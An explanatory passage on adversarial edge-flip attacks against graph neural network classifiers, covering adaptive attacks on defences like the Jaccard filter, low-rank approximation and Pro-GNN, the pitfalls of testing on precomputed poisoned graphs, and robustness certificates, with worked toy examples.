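SPAC is probably more vulnerable to the feature-based defences. It does not use features, so many of the edges it adds should join papers with little in common. In the example with 18 words per paper, the Jaccard filter would delete about four in five of the edges SPAC adds between random pairs. The version of SPAC with a classification loss does use features, but nothing in its objective discourages links between dissimilar papers.

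### Attacks designed against each defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven popular ones before running any experiments. Three were the Jaccard filter, the low-rank approximation and Pro-GNN. Of the other four, GNNGuard ignores edges between nodes with dissimilar representations in each layer, RGCN represents nodes as probability distributions, GRAND trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median.

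They then built an adaptive attack against each one, with a white-box attacker who also knows the defence. The effort varied a lot:

- The Jaccard filter took about half an hour to break. A gradient attack needs no changes, because the gradient is zero for an edge the filter deletes. Nettack only needs to skip those edges.
- The low-rank approximation took three days, because its gradients are unstable. The attack gives each candidate edge i-j a weight, (P_ii + P_jj)/2, that estimates how much of the edge will survive. P is the projection onto the components the defence keeps. Nettack can add the logarithm of this weight to its own score.
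- Pro-GNN needed several adjustments. Flips found with one random seed failed when the model trained with another, so the attack switches between several models with different seeds. It also ignores the singular value term when computing gradients and starts from flips that work against an ordinary GCN.

For the four-node path and a rank-2 approximation, P_ii is 0.28 for the end nodes and 0.72 for the middle ones. The weight is therefore 0.28 for adding edge 1-4 and 0.50 for adding edge 1-3. The weights push the attacker towards well-connected nodes, and on real graphs the successful attacks on the low-rank defence did link nodes of very high degree.

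Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the experiments on Citeseer and on a graph they call Cora ML, which has the same size as the largest connected part of Cora. They used five random splits and tested global and targeted attacks, each as both evasion and poisoning. For each budget they kept the strongest attack they found. They also tuned every defence, and the GCN, to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

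The evaluation summarised robustness across budgets as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For global attacks, it counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links. On average, the area was 40% smaller under the adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. Almost half the defences did worse against global attacks than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings.

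The low-rank approximation fared worst. In the two global settings on Cora ML, its accuracy fell to 24% and 9%, with budgets of at most 5% of the edges. Random guessing among seven classes would give about 14%.

The traces an attack leaves depend on the defence it targets. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks on the low-rank defence changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on a GCN did. Some effective attacks on an ordinary GCN also changed the large ones. Attacks on the Jaccard filter chose pairs of nodes with some words in common, but these pairs were just as likely to be of different classes as in attacks on a GCN, so sharing a word is evidently a poor guide to sharing a topic. Attacks on GNNGuard, which has a stricter rule, linked nodes with very similar features and more often of the same class.

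The same pattern appeared on the large citation graph of computer science papers, where Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a filter that works like the Jaccard filter but uses a similarity measure for continuous features. The filter gave some protection against flips computed for an ordinary GCN, but against an adaptive attack the filtered model did slightly worse than an unfiltered GCN.

### Why precomputed graphs flatter a defence

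Most papers on defences test them on graphs that Nettack or Metattack has already poisoned. Both attacks choose their flips with the linear surrogate, an undefended model. A filter built to remove the kinds of edges chosen with that surrogate will then remove much of the attack, and the attacker gets no chance to use the budget on other edges.

Suppose an attacker on the path targets node 1 and has two edge flips. Node 1 shares a word with nodes 2 and 3 but none with node 4, and all scores stay as before. The Jaccard filter then keeps every edge of the clean path and deletes any edge between nodes 1 and 4.

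| Situation | Flips | Margin of node 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, Nettack | Add 1-4, remove 1-2 | −0.060 |
| Filter, same precomputed graph | Add 1-4, remove 1-2 | 1.000 |
| Filter, attacker who knows it | Add 1-3, remove 1-2 | 0.110 |

With the filter, node 1 has a larger margin on the precomputed graph than the 0.621 it had before the attack, because the filter deletes the false edge and leaves the node with only its own features. An attacker who knows about the filter links node 1 to node 3 instead, which lowers the margin to 0.110. Node 1 is still correctly classified, so the filter has some value, but far less than the precomputed test suggests.

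Testing a defence on poisoned graphs collected from many sources helps only partly. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their collection as a minimum test for new defences, and the graphs made to attack Pro-GNN transferred especially well to other models. But the low-rank approximation defence would have passed part of that test if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the graph that damaged a model most was the one designed to attack it.

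Real attackers rarely know the whole model, which is a fair objection to adaptive attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that attacks without this knowledge also matter for security. A simple filter may well stop someone who runs Nettack unmodified. But an attacker can guess, without knowing the weights, that an operator deletes links between dissimilar papers, and avoiding such links has little downside.

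The older defences are now mostly used to test new attacks. *AHSG* (2024) evaluates its attack against the Jaccard filter, the low-rank approximation, Pro-GNN and RGCN, among others. In 2026, Mafi and colleagues still describe the low-rank approximation and Pro-GNN as the main examples of spectral defences, and note that many GNN defences have proved fragile under adaptive attacks. Their own defence trains the model on worst-case changes to features, so it doesn't address edge flips. Training on attacked graphs is also difficult under poisoning because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, it needs to start from the clean graph, and starting from a poisoned one could reinforce the attack.

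### Guarantees instead of tests

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a better attack may exist. A robustness certificate proves that no set of changes within a given budget can alter a node's prediction. This puts a lower bound on the model's robustness, while successful attacks put an upper bound on it.

With the surrogate's weights fixed, certifying a prediction on the path only requires enumerating every perturbation within the budget. Of the six possible single flips, adding 1-4 gives node 1 its lowest margin, 0.111, so the surrogate's prediction for node 1 is certified for a budget of one. By symmetry, so is its prediction for node 4. Node 2 is not certified, because removing 1-2 lowers its margin to −0.090, and removing 3-4 does the same to node 3. With a budget of two, node 1 is no longer certified either, because the Nettack attack above causes it to be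 misclassified.

These certificates guarantee that at least two of the four nodes stay correct after any single flip. In the actual worst case, three stay correct, because no single flip misclassifies both node 2 and node 3. Checking nodes one at a time lets the attacker use a different flip against each, so it understates how well a model resists a global attack, which must use the same changed graph for all nodes.

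Enumeration quickly becomes impractical on real graphs, since Cora alone has about 6.7 trillion sets of two edge flips. Practical certificates have to bound the effect of all permitted graphs at once, and looser bounds certify fewer nodes. Poisoning is even harder to certify against, because each changed graph also produces different trained weights.

A certificate holds whatever the attacker's objective. If it covers every set of five flips, it covers those that Nettack, Metattack or SPAC would choose, and those chosen by an attacker who knows the defence. But it holds only within a set budget, and a certificate that covered Nettack's full budget could require the model to keep its prediction after the edges have come to favour another class.
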